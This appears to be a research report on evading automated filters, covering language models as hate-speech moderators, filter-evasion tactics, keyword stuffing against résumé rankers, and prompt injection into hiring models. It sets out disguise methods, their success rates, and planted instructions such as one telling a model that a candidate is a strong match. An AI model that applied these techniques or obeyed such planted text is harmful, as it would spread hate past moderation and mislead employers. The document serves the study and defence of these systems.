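A rewritten post counted as a success only if the moderator allowed it and the harmful meaning scored at least 3 out of 5. Jian and colleagues therefore built into their success rate the check that HateBench made separately on a small sample. They tested seven leading language models as moderators, with these results:

| Moderating model | Missed before further rewriting | Success after 12 rounds, all categories | Success after 12 rounds, abuse |
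|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% |

The moderators missed 38.4 percent of the original human-written posts, so the twelve rounds of rewriting roughly doubled the failure rate, to an average of 80.3 percent. The rate rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. The moderators had instructions to allow a post if the evidence was insufficient, and a platform with a stricter policy would probably block more. But the instructions were the same before and after the rewriting, so they can't explain the increase.

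Abuse was the hardest category to disguise, with an average success rate of 62.5 percent. It is the only category that includes hate speech, but the moderators' instructions for it covered swearing, personal insults and curses as well as discriminatory language. Jian and colleagues give no separate figure for attacks on protected groups. All the posts are in Chinese, where writers can disguise a word by swapping in characters that sound or look similar, or by splitting a character into its parts. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other languages.

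Smaller models did even worse. The average success rate for abuse was 95.3 percent against three small open models and versions of them with extra moderation training.

### Can a model judge whether the meaning survived?

EvoHarmBench used a language model to decide whether each rewritten post was still readable. To check its judgement, Jian and colleagues had people review 438 rewritten posts that the moderators had allowed. They found that 228 of the 272 posts the model had rated as readable (84 percent) still conveyed the harmful meaning, but so did 128 of the 166 it had rejected (77 percent).

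The model's rejection of many posts that people could understand doesn't show that the success rate is a conservative lower bound, as Jian and colleagues claim, because their sample deliberately included far more low-rated posts than the results as a whole. If the same error rates hold for the seven leading models, people would accept 84 percent of the 80.3 percent of posts that counted as successes, or 67 percent of all posts. At most, the remaining 19.7 percent could all be posts that the moderator allowed but the model found unreadable. People would understand 77 percent of those, which adds another 15 points. The true rate would then be between about 67 and 82 percent, which is still high, but the reported 80.3 percent is near the top of that range.

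The judging model also had an easier task than an ordinary reader, because it saw the original post next to the rewritten one and only had to recognise a connection. Someone scrolling through a feed has to work out the meaning from the new version alone, although they may have context the model lacked, such as the surrounding conversation.

### How much depends on the rewriting model?

Jian and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to rewrite the posts partly because it was less cautious than other leading models. They then tried two alternatives with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the moderator. With Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the success rate for abuse fell from 48.3 to 24.0 percent. With GPT-5.5 it fell to 1.2 percent, mostly because the model refused, wrote a harmless version or returned a warning, as it did in 79 percent of cases across all five categories. The model that rewrote the posts also did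 the judging each time, so part of the drop may reflect a stricter judge.

The Potsdam team met similar refusals when it tried to generate new hateful texts. GPT-4 had written 321 for Shen and colleagues but wrote none when the Potsdam team used the same prompts. Two newer OpenAI models also wrote none, while an open model from the French company Mistral wrote 1,253. Anyone can download an open model of this kind, so refusals by commercial models hinder only people who depend on those models.

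Posts rewritten to fool one model can also fool others, though less often. Jian and colleagues took posts that their system had rewritten to fool GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and showed them unchanged to the other two. Between 49 and 55 percent succeeded, compared with 72 to 77 percent on the model they were meant for. A user who doesn't know which model a platform uses could therefore practise on a different one, but would have about 30 percent fewer successes.

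## What evidence is there that people evade hate-speech filters on real platforms?

People have disguised hateful posts on real platforms for at least ten years, and some have said openly that they did it to defeat a filter. Tests on the live-streaming site Twitch show that a disguise can get a slur past a filter in everyday use. It is much less clear how many hateful posts stay up because of a disguise, since platforms also miss a great deal of undisguised hate speech.

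### The 2016 code-word campaign

On 22 September 2016, someone started a thread on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan, urging users to replace slurs with the names of technology companies. Google had just announced a machine-learning tool against abusive comments, and Twitter had similar plans. The campaign became known as Operation Google. According to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the board, the aim was to "poison" these tools. Presumably the organisers hoped a filter would miss the hateful posts or learn to block Google's name.

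On /pol/, the word "google" appeared at more than five times its normal rate that day, and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. The burst ended by 26 September, although people on the board kept using the code words. The campaign was barely visible on Twitter. The researchers searched a 1 percent sample of public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of 3 million sampled tweets, which implies roughly 500 across Twitter. This count leaves out tweets that used the code words without a hashtag.

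Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, collected about 250,000 different English tweets from September and October 2016 that contained at least one of six code words. Many of the tweets were harmless, such as those about calling a relative on Skype. The researchers labelled 1,048 tweets as hateful and 951 as harmless, but chose them to make the two groups roughly equal, so the numbers don't show how common the hateful use was. Hateful use peaked around 4 October. They link the peak to the second presidential debate, but that took place on 9 October. The Telegraph had published an article about the code words on 3 October, which may have helped to spread them.

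The declared aim of the code words was to avoid a filter, but they were probably a joke and a sign of membership as much as a disguise. They were in use before Google released Perspective in 2017. Users of /pol/ had little reason to disguise anything, since 12 percent of posts there contained a word from a list of hateful terms, and they went on using the plain slurs as often as before. On Twitter, many people who used one of the antisemitic code words also put triple parentheses around names, which was already a known way of marking someone as Jewish, and hateful tweets were more likely than harmless ones to carry the hashtag #AltRight. Someone who wanted to go unnoticed would have left out the parentheses and the hashtag.

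Neither study checked whether a filter had missed the coded tweets, but Magu and colleagues showed how hard such a code is to block. They trained a simple classifier on their labelled tweets, and it recognised 83 percent of the hateful ones but also flagged 25 percent of the harmless ones. If 1 in 100 tweets containing the code words were hateful, the classifier would catch 83 hateful tweets out of 10,000 tweets and wrongly flag about 2,460 others. However, people can learn such a code quickly. Within weeks, one Twitter user warned another that everyone now knew what the words meant.

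### Coded terms with a second meaning

Dog whistles are an older, subtler kind of code. They have an ordinary meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for a smaller group. "Cosmopolitan", for example, means worldly to most people, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, compiled a glossary of 340 such terms in English, mostly from the United States. Not all of them are hateful. Evangelical Christians, for instance, can use "wonder-working power" to signal their faith to each other.

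Mendelsohn and colleagues write that people use dog whistles to escape both political backlash and automated moderation. But their classification suggests that evading moderation is the main reason for only a few of the terms. They say two types are commonly used to evade moderation: arbitrary new names for a group, like the company names of 2016, and names that sound like the original. These make up 27 of the 340 entries, or 8 percent. Another 87 entries, or 26 percent, only signal the speaker's identity to others who recognize them. These are counts of terms, so a few terms invented for evasion could still account for a large share of the posts.

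Politicians used dog whistles long before there were filters. In the US Congress, racial ones became more common after 1954, when the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools and open racism began to be politically damaging. A politician who uses one can deny having meant anything by it. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 16,550 coded uses. Of these, 3,330 come from speeches in Congress, where there was no filter to avoid, and 13,220 come from Reddit comments, whose writers may have wanted to avoid moderation, to signal to each other, or both. The collection gives the date and forum of each comment but not whether a moderator or a program removed it.

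To build the collection, Kruk and colleagues searched for the glossary's terms and found about 7 million passages. They took a random sample of more than 100,000 and had GPT-4 judge three times whether each use was coded, keeping only those where it gave the same answer every time. When they checked 400 of the results by hand, 85 percent used the term in the coded sense given in the glossary. A few others had a different hidden meaning, and most of the remaining errors were passages that mentioned the coded meaning without endorsing it, for instance to criticise it. A filter that blocked every coded use would therefore also block some posts objecting to the coded meaning.

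Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how the filter Perspective scores hateful sentences that use coded terms. They took 237 sentences with a gap for the name of a group and filled the gaps with ordinary group names, slurs or coded terms, which gave 7,665 sentences. Those with coded terms had the lowest average scores for toxicity, severe toxicity and identity attack, whether the terms were racist, antisemitic or transphobic. Sentences with slurs scored lower on average than those with ordinary group names, perhaps because Perspective didn't recognise some slurs as referring to a group.

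The low scores may be correct, because a Perspective score reflects how many readers would object, and most readers may not understand a coded insult. Such an insult counts as adversarial text only for readers who know the code. Kruk and colleagues showed 100 sentences to 62 crowd workers, half of which contained a dog whistle, or coded term. The workers judged correctly whether a sentence contained one 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4 was correct 85 percent of the time without being given any examples. A dog whistle can therefore be harder for the general public to recognise than for a language model.

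Language models recognise some codes better than others. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3, an older model, to explain the terms in their glossary. It gave the hidden meaning in 56 percent of its answers about terms from mainstream politics, but only 29 percent of those about terms from the internet. It did much better when the prompt explained what a dog whistle was and hinted that the meaning was secret. A platform that asks a model only whether a post is hateful may therefore miss codes that the model could explain if asked directly.

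### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that people adopt to avoid automated moderation, such as a respelled word, an emoji or an agreed substitute. Fillies and colleagues distinguish it from older codes such as dog whistles, which hide their meaning from outsiders. Algospeak is meant to be clear to as many people as possible and obscure only to the software, so the motive is much easier to establish than with dog whistles. Researchers who interviewed content creators collected 70 examples and linked them to moderation on TikTok.

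Many of the people documented evading filters are not posting hate speech. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes people who alter words such as "lesbian" or "dead" because they fear that TikTok will remove or suppress their videos. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes Black creators who use algospeak against moderation that they consider excessive. They worry about shadowbanning, in which a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people. Shadowbanning could cost them money, because TikTok's creator fund required at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views.

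Respelling "lesbian" isn't evasion if the filter would have been wrong to flag it. Users' reports are also evidence of what they believe about TikTok's software, and they can be wrong about which words it penalises. Avoiding the filter may not be their only motive, since some TikTok users disguise words so that only certain people will understand them.

Hateful users could borrow algospeak spellings, but the existence of algospeak doesn't show how often they do or whether it helps them. Testing whether a disguise works requires sending disguised messages through a filter and recording which ones it flags.

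### The audit of Twitch's AutoMod

Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, audited moderation on Twitch, where viewers comment in a live chat beside each video stream. A streamer can turn on AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds back suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them. Twitch suited the audit because the researchers could send hateful messages to private channels that nobody else would see. Few of the 43 large platforms they considered offered both a closed space for testing and adjustable moderation tools, which may be one reason such tests are rare.

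The researchers used three automated accounts: one sent messages, one recorded those that appeared in the chat, and one recorded those that AutoMod held back. Some messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that Twitch blocks messages containing certain words before they reach AutoMod. They counted the missing messages as caught. Twitch kept banning the accounts, so the team had to create about 30. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the team sent around 300,000 messages, including more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets. In the main test, all four of AutoMod's discrimination filters were at their strongest setting.

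| Source of the messages | Hateful messages caught | Harmless messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC: social media posts | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate: texts people wrote to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen: texts written by GPT-3 | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus: tweets from hate groups and their followers | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod missed 78 percent of the hateful messages. A stricter setting hardly helped. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, AutoMod caught 5.3 percent at the weakest active setting and 6.4 percent at the strongest. Some of the misses may not be real failures, because Shukla and colleagues counted an SBIC post as hateful if every annotator had found it offensive, and offensive posts don't always attack a protected group.

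The ToxiGen result shows that hate speech written by a language model can get past a live filter, but researchers sent those messages. Neither this audit nor the studies of coded terms identified a real user who had used a language model to reword a hateful post.

Shukla and colleagues used a language model to check the messages AutoMod missed in three of the datasets, and found no swearing in about 90 percent of them. To test whether AutoMod depended on slurs, they took 110 offensive SBIC posts that it had missed, none of which contained slurs, and replaced the ordinary name of each targeted group with a slur. AutoMod then caught all 110. Since the rest of each sentence stayed the same, the slur must have caused the change. A person can therefore get such a message past AutoMod by using the group's ordinary name, which many people would do without thinking about a filter.

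Shukla and colleagues also tested AutoMod on disguised words. They had GPT-4o write seven sentences for each of 50 sensitive words or phrases, one with the original wording and six with different disguises. AutoMod caught every sentence with the original wording. It caught 42 percent of those with a respelling that sounded the same, 22 percent with added spaces, 20 percent with added punctuation, 14 percent with a combination of methods and 4 percent with symbols in place of some letters. It caught none of the words spelled backwards, but readers might not recognise those either. AutoMod recognised a few notorious slurs in every disguise except the reversed spelling.

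This is good evidence that simple disguises worked on a filter in use at the start of 2025. But each percentage comes from only 50 sentences, and the researchers told GPT-4o to write a different sentence each time, so the wording around the disguised word changed too. They also didn't have readers check whether the disguised words were still understandable.

Mixing harmless messages in with hateful ones, by contrast, did not help the hateful ones get past AutoMod. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful SBIC posts when the researchers sent them alone, and the same 35 when they mixed in 100 harmless posts. AutoMod seems to judge each message separately.

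The audit also helps explain TikTok creators' fears, although it covers another platform. GPT-4o wrote harmless sentences containing sensitive words, such as statements of support for gay people, and AutoMod flagged 89.5 percent of them at a middle setting. A filter like this would give people good reason to disguise their words even when they aren't saying anything hateful.

On a real channel, human moderators might notice what AutoMod missed, and streamers can add their own lists of blocked words. The researchers also didn't test a newer Twitch feature that learns from moderators' decisions.

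### Five commercial services

Smaller websites often buy moderation from another company. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested five such services: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and the moderation feature of Google's Natural Language service. Between March and August 2024 they sent 5 million queries, many of them to find out which words had affected a score. They took texts from SBIC and ToxiGen, which the Twitch audit also used, and from Civil Comments and HateXplain, two collections of mostly explicit hate speech. The table shows the share of hateful texts that each service missed.

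| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Google | 2% | 4% | 22% | 36% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 10% | 42% | 64% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 9% | 53% | 33% |
| Perspective | 21% | 21% | 55% | 75% |

OpenAI's figure for ToxiGen is probably too low. Half of the texts were hateful, and OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 5.6 percent of the harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.3 percent, so the service must have missed about 54 percent of the hateful texts.

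Google's service missed few hateful texts, but it also flagged between 39 and 77 percent of the harmless ones, depending on the dataset. Perspective, by contrast, missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen but flagged only 1 percent of the harmless ones. If someone picked one hateful and one harmless ToxiGen text at random, Perspective would give the hateful one a higher score about 83 percent of the time. Much of its failure therefore came from the score threshold for flagging a text. A website that set a lower threshold would catch more hate speech but also block more harmless comments.

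All five services missed a smaller share of SBIC and ToxiGen than AutoMod did, although the two teams used different samples and labelled SBIC differently. The services also relied heavily on particular words, especially the names of groups. They often flagged neutral sentences that mentioned gay, Jewish or Muslim people, and missed hostile ones that didn't name their target.

Two of the researchers read 5 percent of the HateXplain and ToxiGen texts that the services had missed and judged why. Implicit hate, such as a stereotype or a sarcastic remark, accounted for 19 to 28 percent of the reasons, depending on the service. An unfamiliar name for the group accounted for 8 to 15 percent, and altered spelling for at most 3 percent. In another 7 to 12 percent, they decided that the text wasn't hateful after all.

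The figure for spelling may be low because HateXplain and ToxiGen, which were not collected to study evasion, contain few disguised words. Altered spelling could still fool these services. The result does show that a service can miss a lot of hate speech when hardly anyone is trying to hide it.

### Why a post that stays up proves little

Most of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues tracked stayed up, so a disguised post that stayed up is weak evidence that the disguise worked. Most antisemitic content also stayed up in 2016, when a report cited by Magu and colleagues found that Twitter had removed only about 22 percent of it over ten months. An antisemitic tweet from that autumn would probably have stayed up with or without the code words.

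A disguise matters only to the extent that it improves on these odds:

effect of the disguise = share of disguised posts that stay up − share of plain posts that stay up

The 5,002 disguised posts that Jian and colleagues collected don't show how much disguise helps posts get past moderation, because there is no matching count of plain posts that also got past it. If 85 percent of disguised posts and 80 percent of comparable plain posts stay up, the effect of the disguise is 5 percentage points, but someone who looked only at the disguised posts might think it worked 85 percent of the time.

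Twitch, X and Meta report how much content they act against, but these figures don't show how often people evade filters. A count of removed posts leaves out everything the platform missed. The count could fall because users had learned to disguise their posts, because they were posting less hate speech, or because the platform had relaxed its rules.

The Twitch results suggest that, against a filter like AutoMod, disguise is useful mainly to people who want to use a slur. AutoMod caught every sensitive word in its original spelling but only 0 to 42 percent of the disguised ones, so disguise raised the share that got through by 58 to 100 percentage points. For hostile messages without slurs, disguise could have added no more than about 7 points, because AutoMod already let through 93 to 94 percent of the hateful messages in the two collections of implicit hate.

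### How to measure the effect of a disguise

A better test would use matched pairs. Researchers would take a range of hateful messages and prepare a second version of each that differed only in the disguise. People from the intended audience would confirm that both versions had the same meaning. The researchers would then send all the messages, in random order, through the same live filter with the same settings. If the filter blocks only the plain version in b pairs and only the disguised version in c pairs, then for n pairs

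effect = (b − c) / n

Suppose the board-game forum tests 200 insults to chess players, each in a plain and a disguised version. The filter blocks only the plain version in 70 pairs, only the disguised version in 4, and treats both versions the same in the other 126. Disguising the insults therefore lowers the blocking rate by (70 − 4) / 200 = 0.33, or 33 percentage points.

Shukla and colleagues came close to this design in two experiments. In one, they replaced group names with slurs and kept the rest of each sentence the same, but they used only messages that AutoMod had already missed. In the other, they compared disguised words with plain ones, but in different sentences. Anyone with access to a private Twitch channel could combine the two experiments.

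Even a perfect test of this kind would measure only the filter. On a public platform, other users may report a disguised post, or may fail to recognise it and scroll past. An experiment to measure their reactions would mean publishing hate speech where its targets could see it, which Shukla and colleagues avoided by using closed channels. Researchers could instead record real posts as soon as they appear and compare how long coded and plain ones stay up. This would be weaker evidence, because people who use coded language may post in different communities, where fewer readers would report them anyway.

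Another way to look for evasion is to compare the words people use before and after a platform introduces a filter. If people switch to coded terms to avoid the filter, those terms should become more common and the plain ones less common soon after it starts. On /pol/ in 2016, use of the code words rose after Google's announcement but use of the plain slurs didn't fall, which fits a campaign to provoke Google better than a switch to safer language. The same measurement would be more informative on a platform that had just turned on a filter, because its users would have something to evade.

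## How can added words raise a résumé in keyword and similarity rankings?

Applicants can manipulate a résumé screener by adding words that raise their score, whereas people evade a hate-speech filter by removing or disguising the words it would flag. Keyword matching counts how many of the employer's terms appear in a résumé, and similarity scoring measures how closely the whole résumé resembles the job advertisement, but neither method checks whether the applicant has the skills.

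Employers still rank résumés by keywords and similarity, though both methods are older than screeners based on language models. For *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), researchers interviewed several companies that use language models in hiring and built a screening process from their answers. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, finds the résumés most similar to the job posting, and a language model summarizes résumés. In a process like this, an application that ranks too low for similarity may never reach a recruiter, even if a language model would have judged it favorably.

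### One résumé scored both ways

Suppose the bakery's advertisement lists five terms: baking, customer service, cake decorating, food hygiene and stock control. An applicant's résumé mentions baking and customer service, plus three skills the bakery didn't ask for: driving, gardening and bookkeeping. The keyword score is the share of the required terms that appear in the résumé:

2 / 5 = 40%

For the similarity score, the simplest kind of vector has one entry per term, which is 1 if the text contains the term and 0 if it doesn't. With the bakery's five terms first and the three unrelated skills last, the job's vector J and the résumé's vector R are

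J = (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and R = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1)

Two terms match, and each vector contains five 1s, so the cosine is

2 / (√5 × √5) = 0.40

The applicant now adds the three missing terms. All five match, and R contains eight 1s:

5 / (√5 × √8) = 0.79

The keyword score has risen to 100 percent and the similarity to 0.79, although the applicant still can't decorate a cake. *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems* (2026) models older tracking systems with a simple cut-off, where an applicant advances if the résumé contains at least a set number of the required terms. If the bakery asked for four out of five, the added words would move this applicant from failing to passing.

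The similarity score stays below 1 because of the three unrelated skills. Just deleting them from the original résumé would have raised its score from 0.40 to 0.63. Repetition can also raise the score if the program counts how often each term occurs. Mentioning baking and customer service three times each raises the original résumé's similarity score to 0.59, while its keyword score stays at 40 percent.

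### Rare words and related words

Many programs give some words more weight than others. A common method is TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. In its usual form, the weight of a word in a résumé is

weight = tf × ln(N / df)

where tf is the number of times the word occurs in the résumé, N is the number of documents in the collection and df is the number of those that contain the word. If all 100 applicants to the bakery mention baking, the word has a weight of ln(100/100) = 0 and helps nobody. If only five mention cake decorating, each mention has a weight of ln(100/5), or about 3. The most valuable term to plant is therefore a skill that the job requires and few applicants have.

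Keyword matching and TF-IDF treat different words as unrelated, even when they mean nearly the same thing. *Semantic Candidate-Job Matching* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who has installed public lighting networks and applies for a job in street lighting maintenance. Embedding models reduce this problem by learning, from large amounts of text, which words occur in similar contexts. According to *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026), such a model can match "statistical modeling with Python" to "machine learning using scikit-learn" even though the phrases share no keyword.

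An honest applicant therefore has less need to copy the advertisement's exact words. But added words still change the résumé's vector, and an applicant with access to the model can work out which words bring it closest to the advertisement's vector.

### The 2021 ranking experiment

Samadi, Banerjee and Nilizadeh (2021), in *Attacks against Ranking Algorithms with Text Embeddings*, tested how much such words could change a résumé's rank. They collected 100 real computer-science résumés from LinkedIn, GitHub and personal websites, and chose 50 job descriptions at random from more than 10,000 on the job site Indeed. They ranked the résumés for each job with two programs of their own, one using TF-IDF and the other using the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), an embedding model that turns a text into 512 numbers.

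In the main test, the simulated applicant knew the scoring method but didn't need to know anything about the other applicants. The attack software deleted words from the job description one at a time to find which deletions changed its vector most. It then added each of the 50 most influential words to the résumé separately to find which raised the similarity score most. Finally, it added between 1 and 50 of the best words and ranked the résumé again. The researchers repeated the test with phrases of two and three words.

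On average, a résumé rose about 16 places out of 100 with USE and 25 with TF-IDF. The table shows the average rise for each number of additions that Samadi and colleagues report.

| Added to the résumé | Places gained with USE | Places gained with TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|
| 10 single words | 12 | 48 |
| 10 two-word phrases | 21 | 32 |
| 10 three-word phrases | 25 | 37 |
| 20 single words | 18 | – |
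| 20 two-word phrases | 29 | – |
| 20 three-word phrases | 33 | – |

The average rise of 48 places is close to the maximum. The average starting position among 100 résumés is 50.5, so the average rise would be 49.5 if every altered résumé came first. Ten well-chosen words therefore put almost any of these résumés at or near the top of the TF-IDF ranking. The overall average rise of 25 places is much lower, presumably because it includes résumés with only one or two additions.

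Samadi and colleagues suggest that phrases worked better than single words on USE because USE considers word order. But most of the difference probably comes from the amount of text. Ten two-word phrases contain 20 words, and they gained 21 places, only three more than 20 single words did. More text did not always help, since 50 two-word phrases gained about 28 places, slightly fewer than 20 such phrases did.

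The researchers describe an applicant who adds only words that fit their real expertise, but the software added the highest-scoring words without checking whether they were true. An honest applicant would have fewer words to choose from and probably gain less. The software also altered only one résumé at a time. If all 100 applicants did the same, their average gain would be zero, because a résumé can move up the ranking only if others move down.

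A second set of tests simulated an applicant who didn't know the scoring method but could submit résumés and see the results. Against a screener with simple rules, such as accepting any résumé that mentions Python, a neural network learned which words to add and raised the acceptance rate from 20 to about 100 percent. Most résumés also rose in a harder test against a USE ranking. But the researchers trained the network for that test using word lists from their first attack, which depended on knowing the scoring method, so the result is weak evidence of what an outsider could achieve. Real applicants also rarely get to see their rank and try again.

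### Newer embedding models

A later test of newer models used web search instead of résumés. In *Illusions of Relevance*, Tamber and Lin (2025) inserted a search query's keywords at the beginning of random, unrelated passages and checked where each passage ranked among millions. Across five embedding models, passages with the keywords inserted once reached the top five in 0.4 to 5.4 percent of cases. Inserting the keywords three times raised this to 13 to 32 percent, and repeating the full query three times raised it to 34 to 47 percent. The method worked only slightly less often on the larger of two models from the same family than on the smaller one.

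Search systems often pass the best results to a second, slower model called a reranker, which reads the query and each text together. Some recruitment software has a similar design. *Synapse* (2026), a job recommender, uses cosine similarity to pick 25 postings from about 120,000 and then rescores them. Tamber and Lin tested four rerankers on lists of 100 passages, and repeating the keywords three times in an irrelevant passage put it in the top five in 32 to 43 percent of cases. But when they had GPT-4o grade the passages, it rated at most 1 percent of the keyword-stuffed ones as highly relevant. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), however, keyword stuffing raised one chatbot's score for an irrelevant résumé from 15 to 92 out of 100 and made no difference with two others.

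The search experiments show that newer embedding models still give higher scores to text with repeated keywords, but the percentages don't apply to hiring. A random web passage has little similarity to the query and is ranked against millions of others. A résumé usually resembles the advertisement already, so a small rise in its score can move it above many other résumés. But a résumé is longer than a typical web passage, so a few added words make up a smaller share of it.

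### Where does tailoring end?

Some applicants need to use the job advertisement's vocabulary to get a fair score. SHRM's *Is Your Applicant Tracking System Hurting Your Recruiting Efforts?* summarizes a report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, which found that keyword matching marked people as poor fits when they described their skills in different words from the job description. Career advisers therefore recommend tailoring, which means describing real skills in the employer's terms.

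Samadi and colleagues acknowledge that tailoring a résumé is a well-known practice, but their definition of an attack covers anyone who adds words to improve their rank. In a 2022 University of Texas at Arlington press release, *Keywords can hack the hiring process*, Nilizadeh calls tailoring a résumé with specific keywords "a kind of hack". Defining an attack this way suits an experiment on rankings, but it puts an accurate résumé in the same category as an invented one.

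A more useful test is whether the words are true and whether a recruiter learns anything from them. If the bakery applicant has decorated cakes for years and forgot to mention it, adding the term in plain view is tailoring. Repeating it 40 times is keyword stuffing, because the extra mentions are only for the software. If the applicant has never decorated a cake, even one mention is a false claim. The software can't make these distinctions, since it gives the same score of 0.79 whether the three added skills are real or invented.

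Exaggeration is harder to classify. Someone who took a one-day course in cake decorating could truthfully list it as a skill, but a recruiter would probably want to know how little experience they had. Workday's *Concept: Candidate Skills Match* describes a feature that compares an applicant's skills with those in the job posting. The score doesn't depend on how recently the applicant acquired a skill, how long they used it or their total years of work, so the one-day course could count as much as a ten-year career.

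### Why planted skills survive parsing

Zhang and colleagues suspect that parsing removes hidden commands but keeps planted skills. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) fits this idea with an example in which a parser turns a résumé excerpt into a list of skills such as Python, Numpy and Tableau. Such a list has no place for a command to rank the applicant first, but a parser could add a hidden "Python" to it like any other skill. A program that reads only the list couldn't tell that the word was in white text.

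Parsing does not fully protect against commands if the parser keeps any free text. In August 2026, Workday (2026) introduced an optional feature in which a language model compares the parsed résumé with each of the employer's requirements. The parsed résumé includes the applicant's skills, work experience and summary. A command in the summary could therefore reach the model, although the model might not follow it.

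### What do applicant tracking systems do automatically?

A higher score helps an applicant only if it affects what happens to the application. According to their documentation, large applicant tracking systems use résumés mainly to sort applicants, and reject applicants automatically mainly because of their answers to set questions.

Workday's skills feature labels each match strong, good, fair or low. Workday's *Concept: HiredScore Grades* describes a separate product that grades applicants from A to D so that recruiters can read the most promising applications first. Workday warns that someone with a C or D may still be a great fit. Dayforce's *View Candidate Grades* describes a similar feature that grades outside applicants as soon as they apply, if the employer has set it up.

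Greenhouse, another large provider, sorts applicants into categories such as strong, good, partial and limited matches, and lists those in the same category by application date. An added word therefore helps only if it moves the applicant into a higher category. The employer also chooses which skills count and how much, and Greenhouse recommends selecting four to six, so many words copied from the job advertisement may have no effect. UKG's score is a weighted average of skills, education, work experience and licences, which limits the effect of planted skills. If skills made up a quarter of the total, raising the skills score from 40 to 100 would add only 15 points.

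Greenhouse writes that its matching feature never rejects or advances anyone automatically. Other systems can reject people, but usually because of their answers to questions on the application form. Adding keywords to a résumé doesn't change the results of these questions. Oracle's *Disqualification Question* gives the example of whether someone is entitled to work in the United States. Oracle's *Guidelines for Scoring Questions* explains that employers can also rank applicants by their total score on such questions. In SAP's *How Pre-Screening Questions Feature Works in Recruiting Module*, a wrong answer to a disqualifying question or a total score below the employer's minimum automatically disqualifies the applicant. Employers can't use free-text questions to disqualify people because the software can't identify a correct answer.

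Workday allows more flexible rules. According to Workday's *Steps: Automatically Advance or Decline Candidates*, employers can write their own, using information from the application, the job posting or a questionnaire. Workday's example is declining people who can't legally work in the country. An employer might also be able to write a rule about something the software extracted from a résumé, in which case a planted word could change whether the candidate advances or is declined.

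Sorting can also lead to rejection without an automatic rule. Greenhouse lets recruiters select many applicants and reject them together, so a person may make the decision without reading each résumé. A related question arose in *Mobley v. Workday*, in which applicants allege that Workday's software discriminates by age, among other things. Workday argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California answered that software can take part in a hiring decision even if it can't reject anyone by itself. The order let the age claim proceed as a group case but did not decide whether the software had discriminated.

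The same case suggests that many employers don't turn these features on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday told the court in November that the plaintiffs had described applications to 112 employers that had enabled at least one of three disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. Workday said the applicants reported either rejection or no reply from both groups. The court has not ruled on Workday's claims. If the numbers are right, about four in five of those employers had no Workday match score for an added keyword to raise, though some may have used another company's screening software.

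## How much do planted claims and instructions help in tests with language models?

A language model processes an application as prose, so an applicant can plant persuasive claims or instructions in it as well as keywords. In tests, the benefit has ranged from almost nothing to a first-place ranking nearly every time. It depends on the model, the content of the planted text and how many other applicants have planted text too. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, and none comes from a screening product that an employer had bought.

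### Four kinds of planted text

Mu and colleagues had language models rate real LinkedIn profiles on their three-level scale, from "not a match" to "strong match", before and after adding planted text. They report using 150 pairs of jobs and profiles, and they counted any rise in the rating as a success.

The researchers tested four kinds of planted text: a one-sentence instruction telling the model that the candidate was a strong match, keywords from the job advertisement, an invented job that used the required skills, and false notices that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They put each kind in four places in the profile, and the table shows how often each kind succeeded, averaged over those places. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem in writing before it answers.

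| Model | Instruction | Invented experience | Keywords | False requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 23.3% | 32.8% | 14.3% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, no reasoning | 32.5% | 46.2% | 22.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9% | 26.8% | 9.2% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 29.9% | 38.0% | 18.5% | 52.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 16.2% | 21.3% | 8.5% | 74.1% |
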